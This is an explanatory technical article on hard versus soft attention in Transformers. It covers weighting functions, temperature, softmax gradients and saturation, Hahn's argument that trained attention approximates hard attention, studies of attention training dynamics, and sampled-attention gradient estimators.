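# Hard and soft attention in Transformers: why soft attention is easier to train, and whether trained attention is close to hard

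## Soft attention, hard attention and the argument for studying the hard kind

The Transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, such as the words of a sentence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and essentially all large language models now depend on it (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*). The Transformer's central operation, attention, mixes information from the other words into each word's new representation, in proportions that depend on the words themselves. In soft attention, the version that practitioners train, every word the network can see contributes at least a little.

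Much of the mathematical theory of Transformers concerns hard attention, which takes information only from the word or words that match best. Theorems about hard attention don't automatically hold for soft attention, so anyone who proves them needs some reason to think they apply to real models. Hahn gave a short and influential argument in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019; journal version 2020) that soft attention is easier to train but often behaves like hard attention after training.

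### What an attention head computes

A Transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, or list of numbers. Attention alone does not depend on word order, so the vector also includes a position encoding, which marks the token's place in the sequence.

An attention head is the unit that moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices learned in training to produce a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what kind of information is relevant at that position, the key represents what kind of information the position contains, and the value is the content passed on. In the sentence "The dogs near the gate bark", for instance, a head might match the query at "bark" with the key at "dogs", and the value at "dogs" would then carry the information that the subject is plural.

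The calculation has three steps. For a query $q_i$ at position $i$ and a key $k_j$ at position $j$, the head first computes an attention score, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the square root of their length $d_k$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

A weighting function then turns the scores for one query into nonnegative attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to 1. The head outputs the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. In models that generate text, position $i$ must not receive information from later positions, so the standard method is to set the scores of those positions to minus infinity before computing the weights.

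The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ affects how soft the attention is. If the entries of query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more entries tend to produce scores of larger magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make the gradients of the weighting function extremely small, and they scaled the scores down to counteract this.

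Their model ran eight heads side by side, each with queries and keys of 64 numbers, on token vectors of 512 numbers. The network joins the outputs of the eight heads, multiplies them by a further matrix and adds the result to the vector already at that position. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. These steps make up one layer, and the original Transformer had six layers for reading the input and six for producing the output. Since the feed-forward networks work on one position at a time, only attention moves information between positions, and the weighting function determines how much it can move. Vaswani and colleagues noted that averaging over positions with soft weights reduces the model's "effective resolution", and they proposed using several heads to counteract this.

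### From scores to weights

Soft and hard attention compute the scores in the same way and differ only in the weighting function they then apply. In an example from the lecture notes of Bollig (2026), *Verification of Neural Networks*, a head has four visible positions whose scores for some query are (3, 7, 4, 7). We also assume that the values at these positions are the single numbers 5, 1, 5 and 3.

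Soft attention uses the softmax function, which raises the number $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

The four exponentials are about 20.1, 1096.6, 54.6 and 1096.6, and the weights are about (0.0089, 0.4835, 0.0241, 0.4835). The head outputs 2.10. Every visible position gets a weight above zero because an exponential is always positive, so no position can get a weight of exactly 1 unless it is the only visible one.

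Unique hard attention gives weight 1 to a single position with the highest score and 0 to all others. Here two positions tie at 7, so the definition needs a rule for ties. If the leftmost wins, then

$$\alpha_j = 1 \text{ if } j = \min\{m : s_m = \max(s)\}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

If the leftmost tied position wins, the weights are (0, 1, 0, 0) and the output is 1. If the rightmost wins, they are (0, 0, 0, 1) and the output is 3. Hahn picks the first position in a tie and says the analysis also works under other rules, such as a random choice. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) allows both leftmost and rightmost heads in one model.

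Average-hard attention, also called saturated attention, splits the weight equally among all positions that share the highest score. If $M$ is the set of those positions and $|M|$ their number, then

$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{|M|} \text{ if } j \in M, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

In the example this gives (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) and an output of 2.

These two kinds of hard attention are easy to confuse, partly because the early papers used one name for both. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, used "hard attention" to mean the version that averages over ties. Hahn cited them for the term but used a formula that puts all the weight on one position. The present names came later, and recent papers abbreviate Transformers with unique hard, average-hard and softmax attention as UHAT, AHAT and SMAT. Kolaitis and Sengupta observe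 that, of the three, only softmax attention is widely used in practice.

The treatment of ties changes what a head can do. Positions with equal scores can hold different values, and as Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) explain in their course notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, unique hard attention retrieves only one of these values and cannot sum over the rest. Suppose a head gives every position the same score while reading the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. Average-hard attention returns 0.6, the share of 1s in the string, while leftmost unique hard attention returns the first bit, 1.

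Top-k attention lies between hard and soft. It keeps the $k$ positions with the highest scores, applies the softmax to those alone and gives all others weight 0. With $T_k$ for the set of positions kept,

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{m \in T_k} e^{s_m}} \text{ if } j \in T_k, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

For $k = 3$, the weights in the example are (0, 0.4879, 0.0243, 0.4879). Top-k attention is unique hard attention when $k = 1$, given a rule for breaking ties, and ordinary soft attention when $k$ equals the number of visible positions. For $k = 2$, it agrees with average-hard attention in this example only because the two highest scores are tied. If the last score were 6 instead of 7, top-2 attention would give the second and fourth positions weights of 0.73 and 0.27, whereas average-hard attention would give all the weight to the second.

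### Temperature

A single number connects the soft and hard versions. Before applying the softmax one can divide every score by a temperature $\tau$ greater than zero:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{s_m/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. Lower temperatures increase the differences between scores, and higher ones reduce them. The table shows the effect on the same scores and values.

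| Weighting function | Weights for scores (3, 7, 4, 7) | Output for values (5, 1, 5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, temperature 10 | (0.1965, 0.2932, 0.2172, 0.2932) | 3.24 |
| Softmax, temperature 2 | (0.0574, 0.4240, 0.0946, 0.4240) | 2.46 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | (0.0089, 0.4835, 0.0241, 0.4835) | 2.10 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | (0.0002, 0.4993, 0.0012, 0.4993) | 2.00 |
| Average-hard | (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) | 2 |
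| Leftmost unique hard | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |

The convergence depends on the score gap, the difference between the highest score and the next highest distinct score, which here is 7 − 4 = 3. A position whose score is $g$ below the maximum gets $e^{-g/\tau}$ times the weight of a top position. For the third position, this factor is about 0.05 at temperature 1, about 0.0025 at temperature 0.5 and about 0.000006 at temperature 0.25. The factor is above zero at every positive temperature.

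As the temperature approaches zero, soft attention becomes average-hard attention, which is how Cotterell and colleagues derive the average-hard version. Lowering the temperature does not lead to unique hard attention when there is a tie, because equal scores get equal weights at every temperature. In a near tie, for example if the second score were 7.01, both kinds of hard attention would put all the weight on the second position. The softmax weights at temperature 1 would barely change, and even at temperature 0.01 the second position would have only about 73% of the weight. The fourth position's weight would get close to zero only at a temperature of around 0.001.

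The scaling in the original Transformer is a fixed temperature, since dividing the raw dot products by the square root of 64 is the same as applying a softmax with temperature 8 to them. But training can undo this scaling by making the queries and keys larger, so the formula alone does not determine how sharp a trained head's weights will be.

### The other sense of "hard attention"

"Hard attention" has an older meaning in image captioning. The 2015 model Show, Attend and Tell had a soft and a hard version. According to *Attention-based transformer models for image captioning across languages* (2025), the soft version feeds a weighted mixture of image regions to the part of the network that writes the caption, while the hard version picks one region at random, using the attention weights as probabilities.

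A head that samples a position can read one that doesn't have the highest score. With scores of (3, 7, 4, 7), it would read the first or third position about once in thirty draws, which neither unique nor average-hard attention would do. Each draw would output 5, 1 or 3, and the average would be 2.10, the same as soft attention's output. So sampled attention is "hard" in that it reads one position at a time, but over many draws it reads positions in proportion to their softmax weights, including the small ones.

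Some of the evidence on training concerns sampled hard attention. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (2018), for example, calls hard attention "generally harder to train and less accurate", but by hard attention it means a method that chooses a position at random, as a hidden variable. From here on, "hard attention" on its own means the deterministic kind, unique or average.

### What a model can compute and what it learns

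Theorists like hard attention because it is easier to reason about. In a proof, they can make a head attend to one exact position and receive nothing from the others. Pérez and colleagues also used it because the softmax is not a rational function. Their proof that Transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer, allowed only rational functions on rational numbers of unlimited precision.

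That proof is about what some setting of a model's parameters can compute (expressivity), not what training on a finite amount of data finds in practice (learnability). Pérez and colleagues say that Turing completeness does not ensure that a network can learn algorithms. But if no setting of the parameters computes a function, training cannot find one that does.

Two tasks on strings of bits come up often in this literature. PARITY asks whether the number of 1s is even, and MAJORITY asks whether more than half the bits are 1. (Some authors, including Yang and colleagues, define PARITY by an odd number of 1s, which swaps the answers.) The string 10110 has three 1s out of five, so its answer is no for PARITY and yes for MAJORITY. Flipping any single bit changes the answer to PARITY, however long the string, but can change the answer to MAJORITY only when the count of 1s is close to half. MAJORITY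 suits attention well because a head that averages over all positions computes the share of 1s directly, and the network then only has to compare it with one half. Pérez and colleagues show that a Transformer can recognise strings with more of one symbol than of another even without position encodings.

### Hahn's argument

After defining soft and hard attention, Hahn notes that the one earlier theoretical study of Transformers, by Pérez and colleagues, assumed hard attention. Hahn then gives reasons for this assumption, roughly as follows.

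1. Soft attention is easier to train with gradient descent, and that is why practitioners use it.
2. In trained Transformers, attention often concentrates on one or a few positions.
3. The most important heads are those that clearly focus on a few positions.
4. So attention in trained Transformers often behaves like hard attention.
5. So theorems about hard attention are informative about the Transformers that people use.

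Hahn states steps 2 to 4 almost in these words, citing 2019 studies of trained heads by Voita, Clark and their respective colleagues. The second half of step 1 and all of step 5 are implicit, but without them it is hard to see the purpose of the passage. Hahn words the argument cautiously ("often", "suggesting") and does not rest the whole paper on it. The paper proves that Transformers with unique hard attention cannot recognise PARITY, but it also gives separate results for soft attention.

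The claim that soft attention is easier to train is about gradient descent, which improves a network by repeatedly adjusting each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces its error. To support this claim, researchers should ideally train the same architecture with each kind of attention and show that if the hard version does worse, the cause is optimisation. If soft attention also lets a network compute things that hard attention cannot, then ease of training is only part of the reason for using it, and replacing it with hard attention in a theorem also removes some of what the network can compute.

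Testing the claim about concentration requires a measure of concentration and a definition of "a few". Sequence length also matters. If one position outscores all the others by exactly 3, it gets 87% of the weight among 4 positions but only about 2% among 1,000. A finding from short sentences therefore may not hold for long documents, let alone for the unbounded lengths that theorems usually cover. The claim about important heads also requires a measure of importance that does not presuppose concentration, such as how much a model's performance drops when the head is removed. For that claim to hold, the remaining, more diffuse heads must also matter little as a group.

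Inferring hard behaviour from concentrated weights requires the further assumption that small weights have small effects, because a head's output depends on weights multiplied by values. In the running example, the first position has a weight of only 0.0089, but if its value were 500 instead of 5, the soft output would rise from 2.10 to about 6.5, while the output of average-hard attention would stay at 2. A head can also be concentrated without fitting the unique-hard or average-hard definition, for example if it divides its weight 70 to 30 between two positions. The nearest idealisation of that head would be top-2 attention, which is not the model in Hahn's proof.

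The requirements for the final step depend on the kind of theorem. A proof that hard-attention Transformers can do something carries over only if soft attention can reproduce the construction closely enough through all the layers, and even then it doesn't show that training would find the construction. A proof that they cannot do something carries over only if a soft-attention network cannot use its small attention weights to overcome the limitation. This condition is strict because every visible position has some influence under soft attention. In the example, changing the first value from 5 to 6 changes the soft output by 0.0089 and leaves the hard outputs unchanged. For a task like PARITY, where the answer depends on every bit, the argument has to show that the network cannot use such small differences.

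## Why soft attention gives gradient descent a usable signal

Hahn's argument begins with the claim that soft attention is easier to train by gradient descent. Part of this claim follows from calculus. Gradient descent relies on the effects of very small changes, and with hard attention a very small change in a score usually has no effect.

### The derivative of a hard choice

Suppose a head has three visible positions with scores (2, 1, 0). Leftmost unique hard attention gives them the weights (1, 0, 0). If the second score rises to 1.5, or even to 1.99, the weights stay at (1, 0, 0). Once it passes 2, they jump to (0, 1, 0). In general, if the highest score leads the next by a gap $g$, moving every score by less than $g/2$ leaves the same position on top. The weights are therefore constant around the current scores, and every derivative is exactly zero:

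$$\frac{\partial \alpha_k}{\partial s_j} = 0 \text{ for all } j, k \text{, if one position has the highest score}$$

The derivative doesn't exist at a tie for the highest score, because an arbitrarily small change there can move all the weight from one position to another. Exact ties are a vanishingly small part of all possible score combinations, so the derivative is zero "almost everywhere". Average-hard attention has the same problem, since its weights also jump at a tie, for example from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0, 1, 0). Top-k attention has useful derivatives among the positions it keeps, but none for those it leaves out.

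The query and key matrices affect the error only through the scores, so under hard attention their gradient is zero as well. The value matrix still gets a gradient, but only from the position the head selected. Training can therefore improve the content the head passes on but can't correct the choice of position. The choice may still change by accident, because queries and keys also depend on token vectors, which training alters for other reasons.

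Suppose the values at the three positions are 0, 1 and 0, and the correct output is 1. The hard head reads the first position and outputs 0. Raising the second score by slightly more than 1 would remove the error, but the gradient is zero because it reflects only infinitesimal changes to the scores, which don't change the position the head reads.

This is the usual explanation of why models with hard attention "are difficult to train with gradient-based optimization", in the words of *Saccader* (2019), a paper on image classifiers that use only part of each image. Researchers who train such models replace the missing derivative, for example by sampling positions or using a smooth approximation.

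### The softmax derivative

Softmax weights change smoothly with the scores. Let $Z = \sum_m e^{s_m}$, so that $\alpha_j = e^{s_j}/Z$. A small rise in $s_j$ increases both $e^{s_j}$ and $Z$ at the rate $e^{s_j}$. The quotient rule then gives the effect of a score on its own weight:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial s_j} = \frac{e^{s_j} Z - e^{s_j} e^{s_j}}{Z^2} = \alpha_j (1 - \alpha_j)$$

For any other position $k$, the numerator $e^{s_k}$ stays the same and only $Z$ changes:

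$$\frac{\partial \alpha_k}{\partial s_j} = -\frac{e^{s_k} e^{s_j}}{Z^2} = -\alpha_k \alpha_j$$

Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, derives the same formulas with a temperature $\tau$, which multiplies both by $1/\tau$. The derivatives of the attention weights with respect to any one score sum to zero, because any weight that one position gains comes from the others. If at least two positions are visible and all their scores are finite, none of these derivatives is exactly zero.

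To get from weights to the error, let $L$ be the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Let $u$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to the head's output $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients layer by layer from the end of the network, supplies $u$ from the later layers. Extra weight on position $j$ changes the loss at the rate $b_j = u \cdot v_j$. Combining this with the softmax derivative gives

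$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial \alpha_k}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j \left( b_j - \sum_k \alpha_k b_k \right)$$

The bracket compares position $j$ with the head's current weighted average. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so it raises the scores of positions whose values would reduce the loss more than average and lowers the others. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the same formula for a single Transformer head. Litman points out that it has the form of a standard reinforcement learning update, which makes an action more likely if its reward is better than average. A soft head, however, can compare all positions in one pass through the network instead of trying them one at a time, because its output already includes all of them.

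For scores (2, 1, 0), the softmax weights are about (0.6652, 0.2447, 0.0900). The full set of derivatives, with one row for each weight and one column for each score, is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.2227 & -0.1628 & -0.0599 \\ -0.1628 & 0.1848 & -0.0220 \\ -0.0599 & -0.0220 & 0.0819 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the values (0, 1, 0), the soft head outputs 0.2447 instead of the correct 1. If the loss is half the squared error, then $u = 0.2447 - 1 = -0.7553$. The gradients for the three scores are 0.1230, −0.1396 and 0.0166, so gradient descent raises the second score and lowers the other two. The first score falls more than the third because it has more weight. If we treat the scores as free parameters and use a step size of 1, one step changes them to about (1.88, 1.14, −0.02) and raises the output to 0.294. After four steps, the second position has the highest score.

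### When the weights are already sharp

Multiplying all the scores by 10 gives (20, 10, 0), which has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1. The positions keep the same order and the same values, but almost all the weight is now on the first position.

| Position | Value | Weight, scores (2, 1, 0) | Gradient | Weight, scores (20, 10, 0) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.6652 | 0.1230 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |
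| Second | 1 | 0.2447 | −0.1396 | 0.000045 | −0.000045 |
| Third | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0166 | 0.000000002 | about 10⁻¹³ |

The head's error has grown from 0.755 to nearly 1, but the gradient for the second score is about 3,000 times smaller. At the same step size, the second position would need about 11,000 steps to overtake the first, instead of four. So soft attention becomes hard to train when the scores reach the flat region of the softmax, which researchers call "saturation". Training itself can bring a head there, because growing query and key weights inflate the scores, as *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) describes.

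The step counts apply to plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimiser for Transformers, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which partly compensates when those gradients are all small. Adam helps less if a head is saturated on some inputs and not on others, because the larger gradients then dominate the updates.

A vanishing gradient does no harm if the head already reads the right position, but it is a problem when the head has become confident about the wrong one. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) reports an example from Transformers that learn to assign and add variables. Early in training, attention stayed on syntactic tokens such as "LET" and the equals sign, and the variables to be added got almost no weight. This suppressed the signal the network could have used to learn to use those variables. Accuracy rose quickly once attention to the syntactic tokens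 weakened and the variables got more weight than the syntactic tokens.

Near a tie, however, a low temperature makes the gradient large. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) shows that the derivative there grows in proportion to $1/\tau$, which can make training unstable. With two tied positions, each has a weight of 0.5, and the derivative of either weight with respect to its own score is $0.25/\tau$, or 25 at temperature 0.01. If the scores differ by 0.1 at the same temperature, the derivative is only about 0.005. The derivative of a very sharp softmax is therefore a tall, narrow spike at the tie and close to zero elsewhere. As the temperature approaches zero, it becomes the derivative of the hard choice, which is zero almost everywhere and undefined at ties.

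Very even attention also weakens the signal. If $N$ positions share the weight equally, each has a weight of $1/N$, and the derivative $\alpha_j(1 - \alpha_j)$ is slightly less than $1/N$. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) bounds the gradients of Transformer attention and finds that the bound shrinks to about $1/N$ for even attention and to zero for attention on a single position.

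Weights this small are common in practice. Duvvuri and Dhillon (2024), in *LASER*, examined a 2.2-billion-parameter language model during training and found that about 80% of its attention weights were below 0.001 and about 20% were below 0.0000001. Uniform attention over more than 1,000 tokens would also put every weight below 0.001, so the 80% figure alone doesn't show that attention was sharp. But weights below 0.0000001 are far too small for uniform attention at any ordinary sequence length.

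Duvvuri and Dhillon changed the attention head so that it averages the exponentials of the values and then takes the logarithm, which gives larger gradients when a position has a large value but a small weight. In language models of up to 7.7 billion parameters, this reduced test loss by up to 1.7% and raised average accuracy on other tasks by up to 1.44%. If these gains come from the stronger gradient, weak gradients through the softmax modestly reduce the performance of large Transformers.

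### Learning where to attend and how to use it

The gradient for a score also depends on $u$ and the values, which also depend on training. If all the values are equal, every $b_j$ equals the average and the gradient is zero, however soft the weights are. *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026) proves this as a lemma about very deep Transformers, in which the values can become nearly identical. More generally, the network can learn to attend to a position only if later layers already make some use of the information there.

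The attention weights in turn affect how the values are learned. Agarwal and colleagues show that the gradient for a value is the sum of the error signals $u$ from all the queries that read it, each multiplied by its attention weight. A position with more weight therefore adapts faster to the queries that read it, which makes it more useful to them and raises its score again. Their analysis covers a single Transformer head.

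Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, study this interaction in a simpler model where they can control how well the attention part works. The model classifies a mosaic of $m$ segments, and only one segment, the foreground, determines the label. In one version, the foreground is a picture of a car, a plane or a bird, and the other segments show objects from seven unrelated classes. The training data include the label but not the location of the foreground.

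The model uses a focus network to score each segment and a softmax to turn the scores into weights $a_j$. A classifier then predicts the label. For the image tasks, the focus network and the classifier are small convolutional networks, not Transformers, and the focus network scores each segment separately, without queries and keys.

Let $x_j$ be segment $j$ and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$ for input $x$. Vashisht and Ramaswamy compare three losses:

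$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\log p\Big(y \,\Big|\, \sum_j a_j x_j\Big)$$

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\sum_j a_j \log p(y \mid x_j)$$

$$L_{\text{marginal}} = -\log \sum_j a_j \, p(y \mid x_j)$$

The soft loss blends the segments into one input and classifies the blend. The hard loss classifies every segment separately and averages the resulting losses. The marginal likelihood loss also classifies them separately, but averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose two segments have equal weight and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 from one and 0.1 from the other. The marginal likelihood loss is 0.69, while the hard loss is 1.20, because averaging the logarithms penalises the bad segment more heavily. If one segment has all the weight, the three losses are equal.

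The "hard" loss here is the expected loss under sampled hard attention, whereas Hahn's theorem is about deterministic hard attention. The model takes the highest-scoring segment only at test time. During training, the weights come from a softmax and have ordinary derivatives, so if this loss trains badly, it can't be because a hard choice has zero derivative.

### The incentive to focus

To separate the two parts, Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the weight on the foreground at a value $\alpha$, divided the rest equally among the other segments, and trained only the classifier. The soft training loss eventually approached zero even at moderately large values of $\alpha$. The classifier can learn to recognise a car in a blend that is half car and half other things.

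With the other two losses, the training loss levelled off above zero for every $\alpha$ below 1. The classifier receives background segments on their own, with labels unrelated to their content. If the three classes are equally common, its best prediction for such a segment is a probability of one third for each class. The hard loss, averaged over the whole distribution of examples, therefore cannot fall below $(1 - \alpha) \ln 3$, which is about 0.55 when half the weight is on the foreground.

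They then measured the "focus improvement incentive", which is how much the loss would fall if $\alpha$ rose slightly while the classifier stayed the same. For the soft loss, this incentive was strong at first but faded as $\alpha$ rose and became negligible near 1. For the hard loss, it was weak at small $\alpha$, even after long training of the classifier, and grew as $\alpha$ rose. For the marginal likelihood, it also declined as $\alpha$ rose, but less steeply, and stayed clearly above zero.

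A simplified version of the task, with linear networks and $C$ classes, shows why. One number $\mu$ measures how strongly the classifier separates the classes. The equations that Vashisht and Ramaswamy derive for this version imply the following incentives:

$$I_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\mu (C-1)}{e^{\alpha\mu} + C - 1}, \qquad I_{\text{hard}} = \ln \frac{C e^{\mu}}{e^{\mu} + C - 1}$$

For 20 classes and $\mu = 10$, the soft incentive is 9.2 when the foreground has 5% of the weight, 1.1 at 50% and 0.02 at 90%. It is so small at 90% because the classifier is already almost certain of the correct label, and more weight on the foreground would hardly reduce the loss. The hard incentive is 3.0 in all three cases because it depends on how well the classifier does on single segments.

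But the hard-trained classifier takes very long to get that strong when the focus is poor. With 5% of the weight on the foreground and $\mu = 10$, the soft loss would increase $\mu$ about a thousand times faster than the hard loss. In this simplified version, all three losses lead to the same ideal solution, up to scale, and differ only in how fast they reach it, so the soft loss's advantage is purely one of optimisation, as Hahn's claim requires.

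Each loss had the same computing time in the experiments. The table shows accuracy and, in the last two columns, the share of test examples on which the model both gave the correct label a high probability and focused strongly on the right segment. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 are collections of small images, and HateXplain contains texts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal.

| Task | Accuracy, soft (%) | Accuracy, hard (%) | Accuracy, marginal (%) | Confident label and focus, soft (%) | Confident label and focus, hard (%) |
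|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 5 segments | 75.3 | 63.3 | 77.9 | 37.1 | 37.8 |
| CIFAR10, 20 segments | 65.2 | 42.1 | 71.0 | 23.8 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR100, 5 segments | 83.2 | 46.6 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 13.6 |
| CIFAR100, 20 segments | 72.2 | 8.2 | 69.0 | 67.0 | 1.7 |
| HateXplain, standard embedding | 51.6 | 54.3 | 54.6 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| HateXplain, self-attention embedding | 49.6 | 49.8 | 44.7 | 9.2 | 23.4 |

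On the image tasks, soft training was far more accurate than hard training, and the gap grew with the number of segments. With 20 segments, soft training reached 65.2% accuracy on CIFAR10 and hard training reached 42.1%, where guessing among three classes would give about 33%. On CIFAR100, the accuracies were 72.2% and 8.2%. Some of this gap may arise because the exact hard loss needs more computation, since it runs the classifier once per segment and the soft loss runs it once per example.

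The exception is HateXplain, where hard training was 2.7 percentage points more accurate with a standard word embedding and about equally accurate with an embedding that used self-attention. The model with self-attention is the only one in the table with a Transformer-like component, so these results are weak evidence of how large the gap would be in Transformers.

They do show that soft training can reach a low loss without a confident focus. On CIFAR10 with five segments, the soft model classified 75.3% of test examples correctly, but was confident of both the label and the right segment on only 37.1%. Training first with the soft loss and then with the hard one raised this share to 59.0% and left accuracy about the same, at 76.6%. A loss that allows blended input is easier to train on, but for the same reason it does less to make attention concentrate. Hahn's first two claims therefore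 support each other less than one might expect.

The pressure fades but does not reach zero in finite time. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) proves that unlimited training moves all the weight to one position in a simplified model with trainable values.

### Attention that has to wait for the output layer

At the start of training, attention is usually spread almost evenly across the input, and the later layers have learned nothing. In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) argue that the model first learns what individual words mean for the output. They studied translation models built from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word, with one attention head added.

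Models trained with their attention weights frozen at equal values still learned which input words go with which output words, because those words occurred together. These learned associations also predicted where normally trained models would attend. On one German–English dataset, the position that received the most attention in a normally trained model ranked in the top 5% of positions by these associations in 36% of cases, compared with 7% by chance.

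They then removed this source of knowledge by training the model to copy inputs that were all rearrangements of the same 40 words. Under even attention, every such input has the same average, so the model can't learn which word goes with which output. Training failed in some of the 20 runs. When each input contained 40 words drawn from a set of 60, all 20 runs succeeded. The architecture could express the solution in both cases, so the failures came from training.

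Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, prove a related result for a softmax Transformer with one layer and one head. The network must learn from labelled examples which symbol is the target and decide whether a string of any length contains it. Its output is $\sum_i \beta_i \gamma_i - 1$, where $\gamma_i$ is the total attention on symbol $i$ and $\beta_i$ is an output weight that combines the value matrix and the final layer. An output of 1 means yes and −1 means no. In the ideal solution, the target has an output weight of 2, all other symbols have 0, and attention goes to the target whenever it is present.

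If $\hat{y}$ is the network's output and $y$ the correct answer, the gradient for the attention score of symbol $i$ on one string is

$$(\hat{y} - y)\, \gamma_i \Big( \beta_i - \sum_j \beta_j \gamma_j \Big)$$

This is the general formula from above, with output weights in place of values. If the output weights are all equal, for instance because they start at zero, the gradient is zero. If they are random, the gradient usually isn't zero, but it mostly reflects random differences between the symbols' weights. Attention gets no useful signal about the target symbol until the output layer carries some information about that symbol.

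The output layer can get this information from attention spread evenly over the string. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and the string lengths that Han and Ghoshdastidar use, the target makes up on average 4% of a string that contains it and 0% of one that doesn't. Any other symbol makes up about 2% in both cases. One step of gradient descent on the output weights is enough to make the target stand out from the other symbols, and a step on the attention scores can then move attention towards it.

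Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that taking one gradient step on the output layer, then one on the attention, and then training the output layer further brings the loss as close to zero as desired for every target symbol. Three simpler schedules fail for at least one target: training only the attention, training only the output layer, and taking one attention step before training the output layer. In their experiments with 50 symbols, the successful schedule classified all test strings correctly. Training only the attention gave 50% accuracy, training only the output layer gave 86%, and the attention-first schedule gave 76%. When they trained both parts together in the normal way, the output weights separated first and attention followed.

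The same three-step schedule matched normal training on five of six tasks. On the sixth, deciding whether a string contains both of two target symbols, Han and Ghoshdastidar used four heads. The schedule reached 93% on this task, against 99% for normal training and 94% for training only the attention. They suggest that with several heads and random output weights, some head may favour a target symbol from the start. So the order of learning may matter less in Transformers with many heads.

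In larger Transformers, attention can also lag for another reason. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (2023) notes that if the query, key and value matrices all start near zero, the gradient for the key matrix is tiny because it contains the query matrix as a factor. The value matrix's gradient isn't reduced in this way, so the value matrix grows first. The paper shows the two stages in a four-layer Transformer trained on Wikipedia, but adds that they are usually not visible with common default settings.

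Slow learning of attention can also delay learning in the rest of the network. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small Transformers on tasks such as adding neighbouring numbers in a list. The loss stayed nearly flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, but attention to the right positions increased gradually before the drop. Multiplying the attention on those positions by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it.

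In Gopalani and Hu's tests, starting with the final attention weights and embeddings removed the plateau, but starting with the final feed-forward network did not. This may not conflict with Han and Ghoshdastidar's account, in which the output side has to come first, because their output weights include the value matrix, which Gopalani and Hu still trained from scratch in the feed-forward test.

In *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) found similar plateaus, some lasting hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data). They traced these plateaus to the softmax and shortened them by changing how it behaves in training. Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because the plateau still appeared in Gopalani and Hu's main experiments, which used linear attention and so had no softmax to saturate.

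## Methods for training hard attention and what they cost

The derivative of a hard choice is zero almost everywhere, so training a network with hard attention requires a substitute for that derivative. One approach picks the position at random and works out how the average loss depends on the probabilities. Another uses soft weights, either just to compute the gradients or for most of training before switching to hard choices. These methods add noise, take more computing time or lose accuracy, to widely varying degrees.

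### Sampling a position

In the sampled hard attention of the early image-captioning models, the head draws one position $z$ at random, with the softmax weights as probabilities. A very small change in a score usually leaves a given draw as it was, but it does change the probabilities and therefore the expected loss. If $\ell_j$ is the loss when the head reads position $j$, the derivative of the expected loss is itself an average over draws:

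$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_j} \sum_k \alpha_k \ell_k = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell_z \,(\mathbb{1}[z=j] - \alpha_j)\big]$$

The term in round brackets is $1 - \alpha_j$ if the head drew position $j$ and $-\alpha_j$ if it drew another. It is the derivative of $\log \alpha_z$, which statisticians call the score function (unrelated to attention scores), so the method is known as the score-function estimator, or REINFORCE. At each training step, the head draws a position, the network computes the loss, and the loss times the bracketed term serves as the gradient for each score.

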